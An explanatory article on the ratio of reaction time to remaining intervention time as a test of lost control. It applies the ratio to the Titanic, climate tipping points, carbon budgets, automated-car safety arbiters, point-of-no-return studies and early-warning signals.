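# Reaction time, time left to intervene, and loss of control over slow processes

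## The test and where it comes from

Whether people still control a slow and dangerous process depends on how long their response takes to work and how much time is left to prevent the harm. If the response takes longer than the time left, the harm follows even if everyone acts immediately. In November 2019, seven climate scientists wrote this comparison as a ratio and applied it to climate tipping points, such as the loss of an ice sheet or a rainforest. It also applies to lakes, epidemics, technologies and institutions.

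In Resilience's *Leading Climate Researchers* (2019), David Spratt, a research director at the organisation Breakthrough, used the Titanic to explain the ratio of reaction time to intervention time. Reaction time is the time needed to turn the ship, and intervention time is the time left to change course before it hits the iceberg. Spratt wrote that the Titanic's reaction time was much greater than its intervention time.

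The *Report* of the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry of 1912 allows a rough calculation of how long the Titanic's crew had to avoid the iceberg. A little before 11.40 at night, the look-outs signalled an iceberg ahead, and the officer of the watch ordered the helm hard over almost at once. The ship had turned about two points (22.5 degrees) when it struck. Trials with its sister ship, the Olympic, showed that such a turn takes about 37 seconds, in which the ship covers some 466 yards. The inquiry added a few seconds for giving the order and concluded that the iceberg had been about 500 yards away, a distance the ship would have covered in about 40 seconds at that speed.

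Stopping took far longer than the 40 seconds available. The inquiry's *Testimony of Edward Wilding, recalled* records a naval architect with the shipbuilders describing trials in which the crew reversed both engines at about 18 knots. The ship stopped after about three minutes and 15 seconds and just over 3,000 feet, twice the distance available. Dividing 195 seconds by 40 gives a ratio of nearly 5, which somewhat overstates the shortfall because a braking ship takes longer to reach the ice than one moving at a constant speed. But the Titanic was going faster than 18 knots, and she could not have stopped in time on either measure.

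The result depends on which moment counts as the alert. At 10 o'clock the outgoing officer had told his successor that the ship was within the region where ice had been reported. The collision came about 100 minutes later, so the ratio for stopping, measured from then, was roughly 0.03. Nobody knew at 10 o'clock where the iceberg was, so the sensible response would have been to slow down rather than steer around it, and the ship had ample time to slow down.

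### The formula

The scientists' version appeared in a short box at the end of a comment article in the journal *Nature*. Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019), in *Climate tipping points*, defined an emergency as the product of risk and urgency:

E = R × U = p × D × τ / T

- E is the degree of emergency.
- R is risk, which insurers define as the probability of an event (p) multiplied by the damage it would do (D).
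- U is urgency, the reaction time divided by the intervention time left.
- τ (the Greek letter tau) is the reaction time to an alert. In the climate case it runs until the response has done its work, which means until net emissions have reached zero.
- T is the intervention time left to avoid a bad outcome.

The formula comes with a rule that if τ / T is greater than 1, "we have lost control". Since τ and T are both durations, the ratio has no units. If a response needs 10 years and 20 remain, the ratio is 0.5. If the same response begins 15 years later, with five years left, the ratio is 2.

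The rule does not use p or D, so it tests whether a response can finish in time but does not measure how likely or how bad the outcome is. Lenton and colleagues give figures only for τ and T, so their article never calculates a value of E. The timing test does not need one, which is just as well, because multiplying risk by urgency can give a trivial danger with no time left as high a score as a grave one with time to spare.

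### Thresholds, feedbacks and delays

A threshold, or tipping point, is a level of pressure on a system. If the pressure stays above that level, the system's own feedbacks move it to a different state. The pressure may be warming, deforestation or pollution. Large parts of the Earth system that have such thresholds are called tipping elements. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Climate tipping points*, a press release on the *Nature* article, lists nine that the scientists thought particularly critical. They are the Greenland ice sheet, the West Antarctic ice sheet, parts of the East Antarctic ice sheet, Arctic sea ice, permafrost, the boreal forests, the Amazon rainforest, warm-water corals and the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries heat and salt.

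Usage of "tipping point" varies. The mathematical appendix to *Social tipping processes for sustainability* (2020) uses it for the moment the change begins, though it also gives "triggering time point" as a less ambiguous name. It also defines a precise counterpart to T, the "prevention time", which is the longest time the system can go without intervention and still stay out of a critical state that no available management can correct.

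A feedback is an effect that acts back on its own cause. As the Greenland ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into warmer air, which melts it further. Feedbacks carry a system onward once it has passed its threshold. They can also shorten the time left to prevent something else. Lenton and colleagues put the remaining emissions budget for a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C at about 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. At 40 billion tonnes a year, that would last twelve and a half years. Thawing permafrost could use up 100 billion tonnes of it, dieback of the Amazon 90 billion and dieback of the boreal forests 110 billion. If all three happened, 200 billion tonnes would remain, or five years of emissions.

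One element can also push another towards its threshold, which scientists call a cascade. For instance, meltwater from Greenland may be slowing the Atlantic circulation, and a slower circulation could dry out the Amazon. Lenton and colleagues cite an analysis of 30 types of abrupt shift that found such links for 45% of the possible interactions. The intervention time for one element may therefore depend on what happens to the elements linked to it.

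Lag is the delay between a cause and its effect. Stover (2019), in *What we can learn about climate change from the Titanic*, illustrated lag with the same ship nine months before the *Nature* article. She wrote that even if all carbon emissions stopped overnight, average temperature and sea level would not fall in the coming decades, because the climate system has inertia. Lag makes a timing test hard to apply by eye, because the last useful moment for action can pass while the visible damage is still slight.

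A future change is committed when it will happen whichever of the actions under consideration people take. Commitment need not begin when a system crosses its threshold. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), a paper on early warnings, distinguishes the first crossing from a period afterwards in which strong enough action can still reverse the commitment to tipping. Where such a period exists, T extends past the crossing. Commitment also depends on which actions are considered, because some other measure might still prevent a change that emission cuts no longer can.

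Lock-in means that a process has become very difficult or impossible to redirect. The word usually describes human arrangements, such as a power grid built around one fuel or an institution that its members can no longer reform. Lock-in tends to affect the ratio by lengthening the reaction time, τ. Vinke, Gabrysch and colleagues (2020) argue in *Corona and the climate* that reaction time can depend heavily on existing infrastructure and technology, as well as on information networks, trust in institutions and political leadership.

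### What the ratio gives for the climate

For tipping points, Lenton and colleagues argued that the intervention time left, T, "could already have shrunk towards zero", while the reaction time to reach net zero emissions was "30 years at best". The ratio of reaction time to T would be 3 with ten years left and 30 with one year left, and it grows without limit as T approaches zero. Any T below 30 years fails the test, so the conclusion depends on T being short but not on a precise figure. Lenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is a judgement, writing that "we might already have lost control of whether tipping happens".

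Some evidence supported the judgement. Part of West Antarctica might already have passed its threshold, and models suggested that the Greenland ice sheet could be doomed at 1.5 °C of warming, which might arrive as soon as 2030. Estimates of the danger level had also fallen. Two decades earlier, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had considered large-scale discontinuities likely only above 5 °C. Its 2018 and 2019 reports suggested that tipping points could be exceeded between 1 and 2 °C. Scientists' revised estimates therefore accounted for much of the loss of intervention time, in addition to the years that had passed. The judgement is weakened by using a single T for nine elements. On these figures, Greenland's T was closer to ten years than to zero, while parts of West Antarctica may have had no time left.

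A temperature limit gives a different answer. One way to find T is to divide the remaining carbon budget, the carbon dioxide that people can still emit without exceeding the limit, by current annual emissions. *Threshold, budget and deadline*, a paper on the rhetoric of climate deadlines, describes how this converts a quantity of emissions into a due date. Vinke and colleagues, who include Rockström and Schellnhuber from the *Nature* article, reported in 2020 that the budget for 2 °C would last about 25 years and the budget for 1.5 °C less than eight. They said only that decarbonising the world economy "could take decades". If it takes 20 years, the ratio for 2 °C is 0.8 and control remains, but if it takes 30, the ratio is 1.2 and control has already been lost.

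The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Time for an emergency response*, another release on the *Nature* article, compared calendar dates instead. According to the release, an exit from fossil fuels was unlikely before 2050, and warming would probably pass 1.5 °C by 2040. Counted from 2019, that gives a reaction time of roughly 30 years and roughly 20 years left to intervene. The table compares these cases, counting "decades" as 20 to 30 years.

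| Outcome to avoid | T | τ | τ / T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate tipping (Lenton and colleagues) | near zero | at least 30 years | far above 1 |
| 1.5 °C, from the carbon budget (Vinke and colleagues) | under 8 years | 20 to 30 years | above 2.5 |
| 1.5 °C, from projected dates (Stockholm Resilience Centre) | about 20 years | about 30 years | about 1.5 |
| 2 °C, from the carbon budget (Vinke and colleagues) | about 25 years | 20 to 30 years | 0.8 to 1.2 |

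All four rows describe the same planet at nearly the same date and draw on work by overlapping groups of scientists. The answer to "have we lost control?" is yes for tipping, yes for 1.5 °C and undecided for 2 °C, so a claim that we have lost control means little without a stated outcome.

In the budget rows, T is also the time until the budget runs out if emissions stay at today's level, whereas τ covers a period in which emissions fall. If emissions fell in a straight line to zero over 30 years, the total would equal 15 years of emissions at the present rate. That is within the 25-year budget for 2 °C but over the eight-year budget for 1.5 °C, so the 2 °C row, previously undecided, would pass the test and the 1.5 °C row would still fail.

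Lenton and colleagues added a qualification to the bleakest row. The "saving grace", they wrote, is that the rate at which damage accumulates could remain partly under control. For example, 1.5 °C of warming might melt the ice already committed to melting over 10,000 years, while more than 2 °C might melt it in under 1,000. People may still have some control over how fast a process happens after they can no longer prevent it, and controlling its speed has its own τ and T. Similarly, the officer on the Titanic's bridge closed the watertight doors at the moment of collision, when he could no longer prevent the impact but could still try to limit the flooding.

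### How others have used it

Spratt responded to the formula within a week, focusing on τ. He argued in Resilience that the figure of 30 years reflects what governments regard as physically possible and economically tolerable, and that countries have compressed timetables before, as in the Manhattan Project and the moon landings. If T were 10 to 15 years, governments would have to choose between severe economic disruption and a loss of control. He added that if T were already near zero, research into short-term cooling measures, such as reflecting sunlight, should become a high priority. Such measures would be an attempt to lengthen T while slower ones took effect.

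Vinke and colleagues applied the ratio to COVID-19, where infections grow exponentially and T is short. They wrote that the chance to contain the virus at its source passed in mid-January 2020, several weeks after doctors in Wuhan had reported unusual cases of pneumonia. Countries had a second chance during their own outbreaks, but the United States, Italy, Britain and Spain missed it because they reacted too slowly. Vinke and colleagues also gave a remedy for each variable: mitigation lowers p, adaptation lowers D, good governance shortens τ, and science lengthens T by revealing the danger earlier.

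The meaning of T shifted in the process. In the *Nature* article, T is the time left in which action can still prevent the outcome. Vinke and colleagues define intervention time as the span from the identification of a risk to its impact. The two differ by weeks for an epidemic but may differ by centuries for an ice sheet, because the flooding may arrive that long after the last date on which anyone could have saved the ice. T measured to the impact would therefore still be large when it was already too late to act. Vinke and colleagues' own climate figures avoid this problem, since they count the years until the carbon budget is exhausted.

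The formula has since appeared in Globaia's *Planetary Emergency*, an online explainer for the general public, updated in June 2026, where readers can adjust the four quantities with sliders and try them on four situations. It describes the argument from the ratio as "more urgent than ever", citing the first calendar year above 1.5 °C (2024) and a 2022 study in which five of 16 tipping elements may already have passed their thresholds. These are reasons to think that T has shrunk, but the page gives no new estimate of it. It explains reaction time as "How long until we actually respond?", which could be read as the wait before action starts. On that reading, a government that began cutting emissions tomorrow would have a reaction time of one day, whereas its reaction time as the *Nature* article uses the term would still be at least 30 years.

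<!-- For the editor: this section leaves out the Guardian interview with Schellnhuber (his use of the Titanic, "a control problem", and T of 30 years against τ of 20 for 2 °C). The researcher's tool refused the original and said not to look for it elsewhere, and I saw no decision from you on the Air Mail reprint. The Titanic example rests on Spratt and the 1912 inquiry instead, and the 2 °C case on Vinke and colleagues. If you clear the reprint, the interview can be added. -->

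## How the last useful date for action is worked out

The intervention time left, T, runs out at the last moment when action can still prevent the bad outcome. To find that moment, people work backwards from the outcome. They need a goal, such as keeping warming below 2 °C in 2100, and a model of how the system behaves. They also need a set of permitted actions, because it can be too late for one action but not for another. For instance, a ship too close to the ice to stop may still have time to steer around it.

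### The states that can still be saved

Viability theory, a branch of mathematics that Jean-Pierre Aubin developed, gives the backward calculation a general form. Van Zalinge, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *On determining the point of no return in climate change*, describe it as the study of how to control a changing system so that it stays within certain limits. Its central idea is the viability kernel, the set of states from which at least one permitted course of action keeps the system acceptable:

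K = {x₀ : some permitted action u keeps x(t) in V from t = 0 to t = t*}

- x(t) is the state of the system at time t, such as a ship's position and speed, and x₀ is its state at the start.
- V is the set of acceptable states.
- u is a course of action from the permitted set.
- t* is the end of the period that matters.
- K is the viability kernel.

T is the time the system takes to leave the kernel, K, if nobody intervenes. The system can leave K while it is still in V, the set of acceptable states. For example, a ship is 1,000 feet from the ice, needs 3,000 feet to stop and can only reverse its engines. The ship is undamaged, so it is still in V, but it is outside K because no permitted action will keep it undamaged.

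Real systems also vary randomly, so van Zalinge and colleagues use a version with probabilities. A state belongs to the kernel for probability β if a system starting there has a greater than β chance of staying in V. They applied this to a simple model that calculates global temperature from the sunlight the Earth absorbs and the heat it loses. V was any temperature up to 293 kelvin (about 20 °C), and the period ran from 2030 to 2200. Starting from 288 kelvin and 400 parts per million of carbon dioxide equivalent, the model had a better than 90% chance of staying in V under RCP4.5, one of the standard scenarios for greenhouse gases. Under RCP6.0, which has higher concentrations, none of the starting states they examined had a 50% chance of staying in V.

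Computing a full kernel is hard because the work grows very quickly with the number of variables. Van Zalinge and colleagues note that researchers have done it only for models with few variables, whereas the climate model they wanted to use has about 100,000. They therefore tested a short list of emission cuts instead of searching every possible action, and a date calculated this way holds only for the cuts tested.

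The "prevention time" in *Social tipping processes for sustainability* closely resembles the time left in the kernel, but it also allows for small shocks. The paper's mathematical appendix defines default paths as those a system can follow when nobody deliberately influences it. A condition is critical if a disturbance smaller than some chosen size, ε, could put the system on a default path to a qualitatively different state. It is also unmanageable for a given actor if, after such a disturbance, the system would end in a different state whichever path the actor forced it to follow. The prevention time ends when a default path brings the system to a critical condition that is unmanageable for that actor.

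This definition makes T shorter than it would be if shocks were ignored, because time can run out before any disturbance has happened. It also ties T to a particular actor. In a bank run, for example, the bank's managers may have no time left while a central bank that can lend to it still has several days. So one body may have lost control of a process that another, with more power over it, can still control.

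The paper considers only processes with an intervention time of around ten years, which it treats as a practical limit of human forethought. This limit suits its focus on political change but is a poor filter for slow dangers. A process with 60 years left to intervene and a reaction time of 80 years already fails the timing test, but a ten-year filter would exclude it for another 50 years.

The goal also determines whether T can extend past the threshold. In *Time Dependent Saddle Node Bifurcation* (2016), a mathematical study of tipping, a population can still be saved for a while after it begins to crash. T is therefore longer if the goal is to prevent extinction than if it is to prevent the crash from starting.

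### A car with one emergency manoeuvre

Automated cars have to solve a smaller version of the problem many times a second. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) presents a system in which two or more independent driving programs each build a picture of the surroundings and plan a path. An arbiter then chooses which program drives. For each planned path, the arbiter calculates a "last safe intervention time", the longest the car can keep following that path before it must make an emergency manoeuvre.

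The arbiter takes the planned path up to some future moment and replaces the rest with the emergency manoeuvre. It then calculates the risk along the combined path, using every program's picture of the surroundings. If the risk stays below a set threshold throughout, the car can safely wait until that moment to begin the manoeuvre. The last safe intervention time is the latest moment that passes this check, or zero if none does.

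In the first version of the design, the only emergency manoeuvre is to brake hard along the planned path, so the arbiter tests just that manoeuvre at each moment instead of searching through all the ways a car could escape. This may underestimate T, because a car that can no longer stop in time might still be able to steer around a pedestrian. Hanselaar and colleagues note that engineers could substitute other manoeuvres.

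Some judgement remains even here. Hanselaar and colleagues set the risk threshold at 0.25 to approximate the experimenter's feeling of what risk was unreasonable. They also added time margins to their simulations. The arbiter treated a path as sufficiently safe if the car could follow it for at least another 1.9 seconds, and made the emergency manoeuvre when 0.4 seconds or less remained and no other program offered a suitable path. Between those limits it could wait, because the danger might be a false detection that would disappear at the next check, a tenth of a second later. Waiting is reasonable for a car that has working brakes and will soon recalculate, but a government deciding when to cut emissions has no comparable manoeuvre that it has already tested and can start at once.

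A slower response has to start earlier. A car travelling at 20 metres per second stops in 25 metres if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, but needs 57 metres at a more comfortable 3.5. At its initial speed, the car covers the extra 32 metres in 1.6 seconds, so the gentler braking must begin 1.6 seconds earlier.

The timing test can give the wrong answer for the same car. If an obstacle is 100 metres ahead, the car will hit it in five seconds at its present speed. Gentle braking takes 5.7 seconds to stop the car, so the ratio of braking time to time left is 1.14, which under the test means control is lost. But the car stops with 43 metres to spare, because it slows down throughout those 5.7 seconds and covers much less ground than it would at constant speed.

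### A carbon budget worked backwards

A carbon budget follows the same arithmetic, with the budget in place of the distance and yearly emissions in place of the speed. Let B be the remaining budget, E the present yearly emissions and L the number of years that emissions take to fall to zero in a straight line. If the decline begins after a delay of d years, total emissions have two parts:

- E × d during the delay, while emissions stay at their present level
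- E × L / 2 during the decline, because emissions then average half their present level

The total must not exceed B, so E × d + E × L / 2 ≤ B. Dividing by E and rearranging gives the longest affordable delay:

d = B / E − L / 2

Lenton and colleagues' 2019 figures are B = 500 billion tonnes and E = 40 billion tonnes a year, so B / E is 12.5 years. With a 20-year decline, the longest possible delay is 12.5 − 10 = 2.5 years. With a 30-year decline, it is 12.5 − 15 = −2.5 years, so the cuts should have begun two and a half years earlier.

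There are still two and a half years in which to start the 20-year decline, because emissions fall during the response. Dividing the 20 years by the 12.5 years until the budget runs out ignores that fall, the same mistake as in the car example. It gives a ratio of 1.6, which wrongly implies that control has already been lost.

One way to correct the test is to count the delay in full and the decline at half its length. The ratio becomes (d + L / 2) divided by B / E. For cuts that start immediately, this gives 0.8 for a 20-year decline and 1.2 for a 30-year decline, which agrees with the longer calculation. The factor of one half assumes that the response takes effect at a steady rate. It should be smaller for a response that achieves most of its effect early. A flood barrier that protects nobody until the last gate is in place should count at its full construction time.

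Under the formula, each year of delay takes two years off the longest decline that still fits the budget. The table shows this for the 2019 figures.

| Delay before cuts begin | Longest decline that fits the budget | Cut needed each year (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 25 years | 1.6 |
| 2.5 years | 20 years | 2.0 |
| 5 years | 15 years | 2.7 |
| 7.5 years | 10 years | 4.0 |
| 10 years | 5 years | 8.0 |
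| 12.5 years | 0 years | all 40 at once |

The first five years of delay raise the required yearly cut by about two thirds, and the next five triple it. People who judge the remaining time by the size of next year's cut will therefore see little change for several years, followed by a steep rise.

The result also depends on the shape of the decline. If emissions fall by a constant percentage each year, the total is roughly E divided by that percentage. A fall of 5% a year would add up to about 20 years of present emissions, well over the 12.5 available, while a fall of 8% a year would just fit if it started immediately. The size of B matters too. Subtracting the 100 billion tonnes that thawing permafrost might release leaves 400 billion, or ten years of present emissions, and the 20-year decline then has to start at once.

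At 40 billion tonnes a year, seven years of emissions would have used 280 billion tonnes of the 2019 budget by the end of 2026. The remaining 220 billion would last five and a half years at that rate, or 11 years if emissions fell linearly to zero. A 20-year linear decline that began then would be starting four and a half years too late. This calculation only subtracts emissions from the 2019 estimate. A new estimate of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide would change both the budget and the date.

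### Points of no return for climate action

The budget formula takes B as given. A fuller calculation starts from the temperature goal and uses a climate model to find which emission cuts still achieve it. Van Zalinge and colleagues define the point of no return as the first year in which even the most drastic cut they considered would miss the goal. Their main temperature goal was a 90% chance of staying less than 2 °C above the pre-industrial temperature in 2100.

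Van Zalinge and colleagues needed the range of likely temperatures for many different cuts, but running a large climate model for each one would have taken too long. They instead used linear response theory, which assumes that a system responds in proportion to a small push, so that one large experiment can be used to predict its response to other pushes. For that experiment, they used 200 runs of PlaSim, a climate model from the University of Hamburg, in which the carbon dioxide concentration doubled instantly. They worked out the average response and its spread, then tested their method on 200 other runs in which carbon dioxide grew by 1% a year. The method predicted the average in those runs closely, but the spread only roughly.

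The dates depended heavily on what people could control. In the first version, they controlled the concentration of greenhouse gases directly and could bring it down towards 400 parts per million over about a century, which put the point of no return around 2050. In the second and more realistic version, they controlled emissions, which fell by a constant percentage and reached 37% of their initial level after 25 years. The point of no return was then 2022, 2026 or 2029, depending on how emissions had changed before the cuts.

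The difference of about 30 years arises because carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time, so its concentration can keep rising after emissions begin to fall. Anyone who treats the concentration as something a government can set will therefore overestimate T by decades.

Van Zalinge and colleagues warn against giving much weight to the exact years. PlaSim warms too strongly in response to carbon dioxide, so they scaled its response down. They also left out uncertainty about how much carbon dioxide the oceans and land absorb, and think that including it would very likely make the date earlier.

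Their simpler model, the one with the 293-kelvin limit, shows how much the result can depend on tolerance for risk. They allowed the temperature to be outside the acceptable range for up to 20 years and assumed very rapid removal of greenhouse gases once action began. Under RCP4.5, the point of no return was 2127 for a required probability of 80%, 2088 for 90% and 2058 for 99%. In PlaSim, with concentrations under direct control, the same change in the required probability moved the date by only six years, from 2057 to 2051. The simple model had deliberately large random variations, to illustrate the idea, whereas PlaSim had small ones, and a cautious decision-maker has to act earlier when a system is less predictable.

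The simple model also had two versions, one of which could tip between two stable climates. In that version, the point of no return came four to seven years earlier because the temperature left the acceptable range at a lower concentration of greenhouse gases.

Three of the same researchers produced a more realistic calculation a year later. Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *The point of no return for climate action*, fitted a model with random variation to the results of several dozen climate models from an international comparison project. Again the goal concerned the temperature in 2100. Emissions grew by 1% a year until action began, and then the share of energy from sources without carbon emissions rose from 14% at one of three speeds:

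- In the moderate case, the share rose by 2 percentage points a year and reached 100% after 43 years.
- In the fast case, it rose by 5 points a year and reached 100% after about 17 years.
- In the extreme case, it reached 100% immediately, which is the physical limit of what cuts can do.

The table gives the last useful starting dates that Aengenheyster and colleagues found, assuming no carbon dioxide is removed from the air. The percentages are the required chances of meeting the goal.

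| Goal and speed of cuts | 50% | 67% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C, moderate | 2022 | 2018 | impossible | impossible |
| 1.5 °C, fast | 2032 | 2027 | 2020 | 2016 |
| 1.5 °C, extreme | 2038 | 2034 | 2026 | 2022 |
| 2 °C, moderate | 2040 | 2035 | 2026 | 2022 |
| 2 °C, fast | 2050 | 2045 | 2036 | 2032 |
| 2 °C, extreme | 2056 | 2051 | 2042 | 2038 |

The headline of Utrecht University's press release, *Deadline for climate action*, gave 2035 as the deadline for decisive action. That is one of these 24 results, and it assumes moderate cuts and a two-in-three chance of staying below 2 °C. Requiring a nine-in-ten chance instead would bring the deadline forward to 2026, and assuming the fast cuts instead of the moderate ones would delay it to 2045.

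Moving from moderate to fast cuts moves the last useful date about ten years later. The budget formula gives a similar figure of 13 years, half the difference between 43 and 17, although it assumes constant emissions and here they grow before the cuts begin. Accepting a one-in-three risk of failure instead of one in ten adds another seven to nine years, and relaxing the goal from 1.5 to 2 °C adds about 16. Together, these choices move the date far more than the uncertain numbers in the model do. For example, a 10% error in one of the warming timescales moved it by three to four years.

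The moderate cuts require the share of renewable energy to grow by two percentage points a year. Aengenheyster and colleagues point out that it had risen only from 13.55% in 2005 to 14% in 2015, which is less than one-fortieth of that pace. If societies could not manage the faster growth, the last useful date for limiting warming to 2 °C was earlier than 2035. A calculation that used the pace of 2005 to 2015 would have found no time left.

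Adding an action to the permitted set moves the date later. When Aengenheyster and colleagues included large-scale removal of carbon dioxide from the air, starting in 2061, most of the dates moved six to ten years later. The moderate path to 1.5 °C could then begin in 2026 instead of 2018 and still have about a two-in-three chance of success. But those extra eight years depend on the removal taking place decades afterward. If it didn't, the last useful date would have been 2018, which would already have passed.

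The two studies' results are closer than their headline dates. Van Zalinge and colleagues required a 90% chance of meeting the 2 °C goal and found last dates for action from 2022 to 2029. For the same goal and probability, the later study found 2026 for moderate cuts. Its headline date of 2035 is later mostly because it allows a larger risk of missing the goal.

Aengenheyster and colleagues say that their values may be a little optimistic, because they treated gases other than carbon dioxide only roughly and allowed the temperature to exceed the limit before 2100. The dates also depend on the pre-industrial baseline. Measuring warming from the eighteenth century instead of 1861 to 1880 adds 0.13 °C to the present total and moves the moderate date for an even chance of staying within 1.5 °C from 2022 to 2016.

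A goal for 2100 is also a weak guide to tipping, because a system may tip while the temperature is temporarily too high. *Investigating climate tipping points under various emission reduction and carbon capture scenarios* (2020) instead used a model to test whether the carbon dioxide concentration ever passed a tipping level, varying the number of years before a linear cut in emissions began. The concentration rose for a while in every case, so the result depended on the height of the peak. For the same limit, a goal that forbids any crossing must give a date at least as early as one that applies only at the end of the century.

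### Why T should be a range

Each column of the table above gives a different T for the same goal and the same cuts, because nobody knows exactly how the climate will respond. Using the average T in the timing test instead of the full range can hide most of the danger.

Suppose that T is 10, 20, 40 or 80 years, each with a probability of one quarter, and that the reaction time τ is 30 years. The response will be late if T is 10 or 20 years, so the chance of being late is one half. By the test, however, control appears to remain, because the mean of T is 37.5 years and τ divided by the mean is 0.8. If τ is 15 years, the ratio is 0.4 and the response is late only if T is 10 years, so the chance of being late is one quarter.

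The ratio can mislead because long values of T lower it without making lateness less likely. If the largest possible value were 200 years instead of 80, the mean would rise to 67.5 and the ratio would fall to 0.44. The chance of being late would still be one half, because the extra time would come only in the case that already had the most.

Averaging the ratios instead of the times does not solve the problem. With τ at 30 years, the four ratios are 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, and their mean is 1.4, whereas averaging the times first gives a ratio below 1. The useful quantity is the probability that τ is greater than T, which means the same thing however the times are distributed.

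Aengenheyster and colleagues' dates are in effect a distribution of this kind. With fast cuts, the risk of missing the 2 °C goal is 5% if the cuts start in 2032, 10% in 2036, 33% in 2045 and 50% in 2050. They also ran the model without its random variation, which gave a single date of 2048. A government that started cuts in that year would still have a risk of failure between one third and one half.

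The range may not narrow in time to help. Because temperature varies from year to year, Aengenheyster and colleagues expect people to recognise only in hindsight, from long-term averages, that a limit has been crossed. They see this as a reason for more caution in choosing when to act. The reaction time, τ, is also uncertain. If τ in the example is equally likely to be 15 or 30 years, whatever the value of T, the chance of being late is the average of one quarter and one half, or three in eight.

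<!-- For the editor: two items in the brief are missing. The researcher found no newer carbon budget (both searches were refused) and no later recalculation of the point of no return, so the section subtracts seven years of emissions from the 2019 budget instead. The account of Aubin's viability theory rests on van Zalinge and colleagues, since nobody opened a text by Aubin. -->

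## What makes up the reaction time

A reaction time, τ, of 37 seconds or 30 years is the sum of four shorter periods:

- Detecting lasts until someone is confident enough that the system is changing to issue a warning.
- Deciding lasts until the people with the power to respond agree on what to do.
- Acting lasts until they have carried out the decision.
- Waiting lasts until the system has responded to what they did.

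The longest part of the reaction time, τ, differs from case to case. On the Titanic, the officer gave his order within seconds, and most of τ was the time the ship took to turn. For the climate, most of τ is the time it takes to replace the equipment that burns fossil fuels. Around a lake, farmers can stop spreading fertiliser within a season, but the phosphorus already in their soil may keep washing into the water for decades.

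Reaction time can be counted from the first sign of change in the data or from scientists' later warning. Suppose detection takes 10 years and the rest of the response takes 30. Counting from the first sign means comparing 40 years with T, the time left to intervene at that point, while counting from the warning means comparing 30 years with T minus 10. The two ratios differ, but both methods give the same answer about whether the response will be late.

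### From the warning to the effect

Du Plessis and colleagues, in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, set out a timeline of what follows a warning. Written as a condition for preventing the change, it becomes:

τ_dec + τ_act + τ_sys ≤ δ + τ_rev

- τ_dec is the decision delay.
- τ_act is the action delay, which lasts until the action begins to take effect.
- τ_sys is the further time until the effect is strong enough to turn the system back.
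- δ (the Greek letter delta) is the lead time, from the warning to the crossing of the threshold.
- τ_rev is the period after the crossing in which strong enough action can still reverse the commitment to tipping. It is zero for some systems.

The left side is the reaction time counted from the warning, and the right side is the intervention time left, T.

For example, if scientists warn in 2030 that a system will cross its threshold in 2050, and the change will remain reversible for five years after that, the deadline is 2055. If governments need five years to decide, ten to act and eight more to turn the system back, they finish in 2053, after the crossing but before the deadline. If they need ten years to decide, they finish in 2058, three years after the deadline.

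Action can also fail because it is too weak, however early it starts. Governments then pay for it without getting the result they wanted, although Du Plessis and colleagues point out that it may still delay the tipping and the damage that follows.

Adaptation, such as building sea walls, prepares for a change instead of preventing it, so it has a different deadline. People may still have time to adapt after it is too late to prevent the change. If the warning was false, they will have paid for protection they did not need.

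The decision delay depends partly on the warning. Du Plessis and colleagues cite evidence that people cooperate less when they are unsure where a threshold lies. Scientists who wait for better data may therefore get a faster decision, but waiting uses up lead time. They can compromise by sending decision-makers the few facts they need most, then a full assessment later.

### How a system can give warning

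Many early warnings rely on critical slowing down, the tendency of a system to recover more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches a threshold. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2015), in *Resilience indicators*, explain that slow recovery may indicate that an ecosystem could easily tip into a different state.

Recovery slows because the processes that return the system to normal no longer outpace the opposing ones by as much. For instance, a clear lake that receives an extra dose of phosphorus buries it or flushes it out faster than the sediment releases more. As pollution increases, the difference between these rates shrinks, so the same dose takes longer to disappear. At the threshold, the rates are equal and the lake does not recover.

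Scientists can rarely disturb a lake or an ocean on purpose, so they look for slow recovery in its natural fluctuations. If recovery is slow, an unusually high measurement tends to be followed by another high one, because the system has not had time to return to normal. A simple model describes this:

y_next = φ × y_now + a random disturbance, where φ = e^(−h/s)

- y is the system's distance from its normal state.
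- h is the time between measurements.
- s is the system timescale, which measures how slowly the system recovers.
- φ (the Greek letter phi) is the lag-one autocorrelation, the correlation between each measurement and the next.

With monthly measurements, a system timescale s of two months gives φ = 0.61, and one of ten months gives φ = 0.90. As the system approaches its threshold, s grows without limit and φ approaches 1. The variance, which measures the size of the fluctuations, grows in proportion to s, so it would increase fivefold as s rises from two months to ten.

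Most of the increase in s comes late. Near a fold, the kind of threshold researchers most often assume, recovery speed is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance. When the pressure has covered three quarters of the distance to the threshold, s has only doubled, and it reaches ten times its original value when 1% of the distance remains.

Detecting even a doubling of variance takes a long record. In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) derived a formula for the shortest record that would show an increase in variance with 95% confidence. By that formula, the record must be about 80 times as long as the system's original timescale, which is less than seven years for a system that recovers in a month but 8,000 years for one that recovers in a century. Critical slowing down is therefore least useful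 for the slowest systems. Van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer discuss the lack of warning in such systems in *No warning for slow transitions* (2021).

Critical slowing down also depends on four assumptions that Du Plessis and colleagues say researchers do not always state:

- The system tips because slowly increasing pressure removes its stable state. A glacial lake that drains after one extreme rainfall may give no such warning.
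- Random disturbances are small and simple. The ocean may break this assumption, because it has irregular variations of its own that last for decades.
- The record is long, frequent and accurate enough. If technicians change instruments or fill gaps in the data, they can change the variance without any change in the system.
- The pressure changes slowly and in a consistent direction, and the system is close enough to its threshold for the simple model to apply.

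If any of these is wrong, the method can miss a real danger or raise a false alarm. Deep-learning programs trained on simulated tipping events sometimes give earlier warnings, but Du Plessis and colleagues report that they are still prone to false alarms, especially for systems unlike those in their training data.

### False alarms, missed events and the value of a warning

To score a warning method, researchers need to test it on systems that tip and systems that do not. Sensitivity is the share of tipping events the method detects, and specificity is the share of safe cases in which it raises no alarm. Lowering the level that triggers an alarm increases sensitivity but reduces specificity. Researchers plot this trade-off on a receiver operating characteristic curve, which shows the rates of true and false alarms at every trigger level.

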